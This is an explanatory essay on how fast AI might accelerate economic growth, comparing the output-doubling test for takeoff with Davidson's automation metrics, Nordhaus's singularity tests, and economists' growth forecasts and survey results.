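Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, one commenter argued that rapid progress made a fast takeoff look more likely. Superintelligent AI would probably double world output in a year or less, and for takeoff to be slow, weaker systems must double it first. If superintelligence is only a few years away, those systems have little time to spread through the economy.

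The condition for slow takeoff is demanding. Suppose output has been growing by 3% a year and the first one-year doubling begins as soon as superintelligence arrives. For takeoff to be slow, output must grow fast enough between now and then to make up for the years of 3% growth that fall within the four-year interval.

| Years until superintelligence | Average annual growth needed from now until then |
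|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 19% |

If superintelligence is ten years away, growth can stay ordinary for six years and takeoff can still be slow, as long as output then grows 19% a year for four years. A slow takeoff would require growth to average 37% a year starting now if superintelligence is two years away.

The argument depends on superintelligence transforming the economy almost at once. Some people expect human-level AI very soon but think it will take a long time to change the world. If annual growth took several years to reach 100% after superintelligence arrived, output could complete a four-year doubling in the meantime, and short timelines would matter much less.

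*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* contrasts "slow, continuous" with "fast, discontinuous" takeoff, so it is concerned with sudden jumps rather than the order of two output doublings. Its claim that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short therefore only appears to contradict the claim that short timelines make a slow takeoff less likely under the output test. AI could improve soon and without any jump, yet still leave businesses too little time to double world output.

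Raemon argues that a slow takeoff brings powerful AI sooner. Davidson agrees in his *Takeoff speeds report*, the detailed version of his 2023 study, but only if the amount of training needed to reach human-level AI is held fixed. Short timelines therefore go with slow takeoff if someone is unsure how much weaker AI will help researchers, but with fast takeoff if they are unsure how hard human-level AI is to build, as in Davidson's simulations with lower training requirements.

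### From output to automation

Davidson tried several measures of takeoff before choosing one. He began with the ratio between one doubling time and the next, counting a ratio of four or more as fast and two or less as slow. In his example, output doubles in 24 years, then in eight, then two, then one, which gives ratios of 3, 4 and 2. This example counts as slow under the doubling test, because the two-year doubling fits within four years and ends before the one-year doubling begins. On Davidson's scale, however, the step from eight years to two is fast because its ratio is 4.

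According to *Takeoff speeds report*, Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2. He gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8, which is twice his threshold for a fast takeoff.

He also considered how long growth would take to rise from 5% to 20% a year. World output last grew by more than 5% in a single year in 2006, so sustained growth above that would be a sign something unusual was happening. At 20%, he expected people to struggle to keep up. This measure is easier to picture than a ratio, though he admitted that both thresholds are fairly arbitrary.

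In the end he put more weight on the time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, the measure used in his simulation. If equipment is short, ten times as many AI workers might fall far short of doubling output. The share of tasks AI can do avoids that problem, but he says nobody can straightforwardly measure it today. Kokotajlo, who thinks power could shift before growth accelerates, would instead look at conditions such as warning shots and the number of competing projects.

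### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Economists rarely use the doubling test, and none of the forecasts and surveys described below addresses which doubling would come first. The nearest equivalent is in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), where William Nordhaus examined whether computing and AI were about to accelerate growth sharply. He defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, which is almost exactly the rate that doubles output in four years.

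He argued that the answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, above all human work. If it can do so easily, firms respond to cheaper computing by using so much more of it that capital (machines, buildings and software) takes a growing share of income. Growth then speeds up even if technology improves at a constant rate. He looked for six signs of this in American data up to about 2014.

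| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Time to 20% growth on past trends |
|---|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | About 100 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | – |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes | More than 100 years |
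| Productivity is accelerating outside information technology | No | – |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In the published version (Nordhaus 2021), he presents the tests as ones economists can keep applying to get early warning.

The long waits follow partly from how slowly shares of income change. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus set the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. With an elasticity of *σ*, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises in proportion to

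(effective capital per worker)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*),

where effective capital counts a machine that is twice as productive as two machines. At 1.25 the exponent is only 0.2. In Nordhaus's example, growth begins to accelerate once capital earns more than 80% of income. If capital starts with a third of income, the ratio has to rise from 0.5 to 4, or eightfold. This takes 109 years if effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year, but only 26 years if it grows by 50%. His results therefore describe how long the old trends would take, and they would change a great deal if AI made effective capital grow much faster.

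Recent productivity figures haven't clearly changed the result of the second test. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks American productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that estimates the underlying gains were close to zero, excluding the effect of AI-related investment. The article adds that tighter immigration policy raised average productivity by removing workers from less productive industries. Even without these doubts, one good year would be weak evidence of an acceleration.

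Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites both Nordhaus's conclusion and models in which growth explodes because AI automates research or replaces human labour. These are compatible because Nordhaus extrapolated trends from a period when computers mostly assisted people, while the models describe what would happen if machines could replace people.

### What economists mean by explosive growth

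In some economic models, "explosive" growth means that output would become infinite within a finite time. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses the word this way. In its model, a growing economy produces more data, which makes machines more productive, and people invest part of the extra output in more machines. Growth is explosive if machines' productivity rises in proportion to *Y*^*ω*, where *Y* is output and *ω* is positive.

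In the simplest version, output is the number of machines times their productivity, and *ω* lies between zero and one. The growth rate is then also proportional to *Y*^*ω*, so it rises by a factor of 2^*ω* each time output doubles. That factor is less than two, well below the limit of four for hyperbolic curves. Growth that is explosive in this model would therefore be a slow takeoff.

Others use "explosive" for any growth above a threshold, often 30% a year. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. On a related question, the median forecast for the first such year was 2055, with a range from 2035 to 2123. That question compares output with its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a disaster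 wouldn't count. A single year of 30% growth is much easier to achieve than a doubling over four years. If it followed three years of 3% growth, output would be only 42% higher than at the start of the four years.

### Forecasts from 0.07 to 18 percent

Most economists' published forecasts are far below either threshold. Acemoglu's estimate, one of the lowest, is a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.7 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.5 to 1.3 depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points a year. Even if that were added to world growth of 3%, output would take almost 16 years to double.

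At the other extreme, Korinek has modelled scenarios with growth of 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calls this a 25-fold difference from Acemoglu's forecast, but that compares one year of Korinek's growth with ten years of Acemoglu's gains. On an annual basis, the difference is more than 200-fold. Even so, growth of exactly 18% a year would raise output by 94% in four years, just short of a doubling.

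Company spending is another way to infer what people expect. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025. Forecasters expected that figure to roughly double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter reason that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, the planned investment makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The effect on total output would depend on the sector's size. If it made up 5% of the economy and kept that share, a 2.7-fold increase in its output would raise the total by about 5%.

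### A survey of economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours to complete on average. Participants forecast American economic growth in general, and then under three scenarios for how capable AI would be by 2030.

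In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

| Median forecast of annual US growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
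|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Participants also gave a high figure that they thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the median high figure was 7% among economists and 9.3% among AI experts. Even at 9.3%, output would take almost eight years to double.

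The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes the economists' reasons, which include the decades businesses took to benefit from electricity and computers, an ageing population, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several economists pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That is a fair reason for caution, but a weaker one if machines can do most human work, which is also unprecedented.

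The survey also has limits as evidence about takeoff. It covers only the United States. The medians don't show the minority of AI experts who forecast growth well above 10%. The institute calls the participants leading economists, but only two came from the group of well-known economists that the researchers set out to recruit, and 37% had published in one of the top five journals. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference.

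### Disagreements about AI, the economy and the measure

The survey fixes AI's abilities in each scenario, so researchers can separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from beliefs about how quickly AI would improve.

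If the economists doubled their probability for the rapid scenario from 14% to 28%, their expected growth in the late 2040s would rise by about 0.15 percentage points, because they expect growth of 3.5% in that scenario. The same change in probability would raise the forecast of someone who expected 30% growth in that scenario by almost four points.

Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about what AI will be able to do. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu thinks AI will struggle with tasks that have no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class, because in such tasks it can only imitate average human performance. Korinek thinks tasks vary gradually in difficulty and that AI will keep progressing to harder ones. Wages could help show who is right. Acemoglu's view would gain support if copywriters' pay fell while nurses' and electricians' pay held up, and Korinek's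 would if pay gaps between occupations narrowed faster than retraining could explain.

Whether hospitals, insurers and licensing boards will let capable AI do the work is a question about the economy. Whether AI can automate research is partly a question about AI and partly one about the economy, since it depends on AI's abilities and on how much harder new ideas become to find. The argument from short timelines also combines the two, because it relies on assumptions about when superintelligence will arrive and how much businesses can do with weaker systems before then.

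Some people disagree even when they expect the same events. Kokotajlo's chance of a fast takeoff went from 70% to 85% only because he switched to the doubling test. Some survey respondents who forecast the highest growth doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure in such a changed world. Trammell, who helped run the survey, doubts that any single number can fully summarize output when AI creates new goods.
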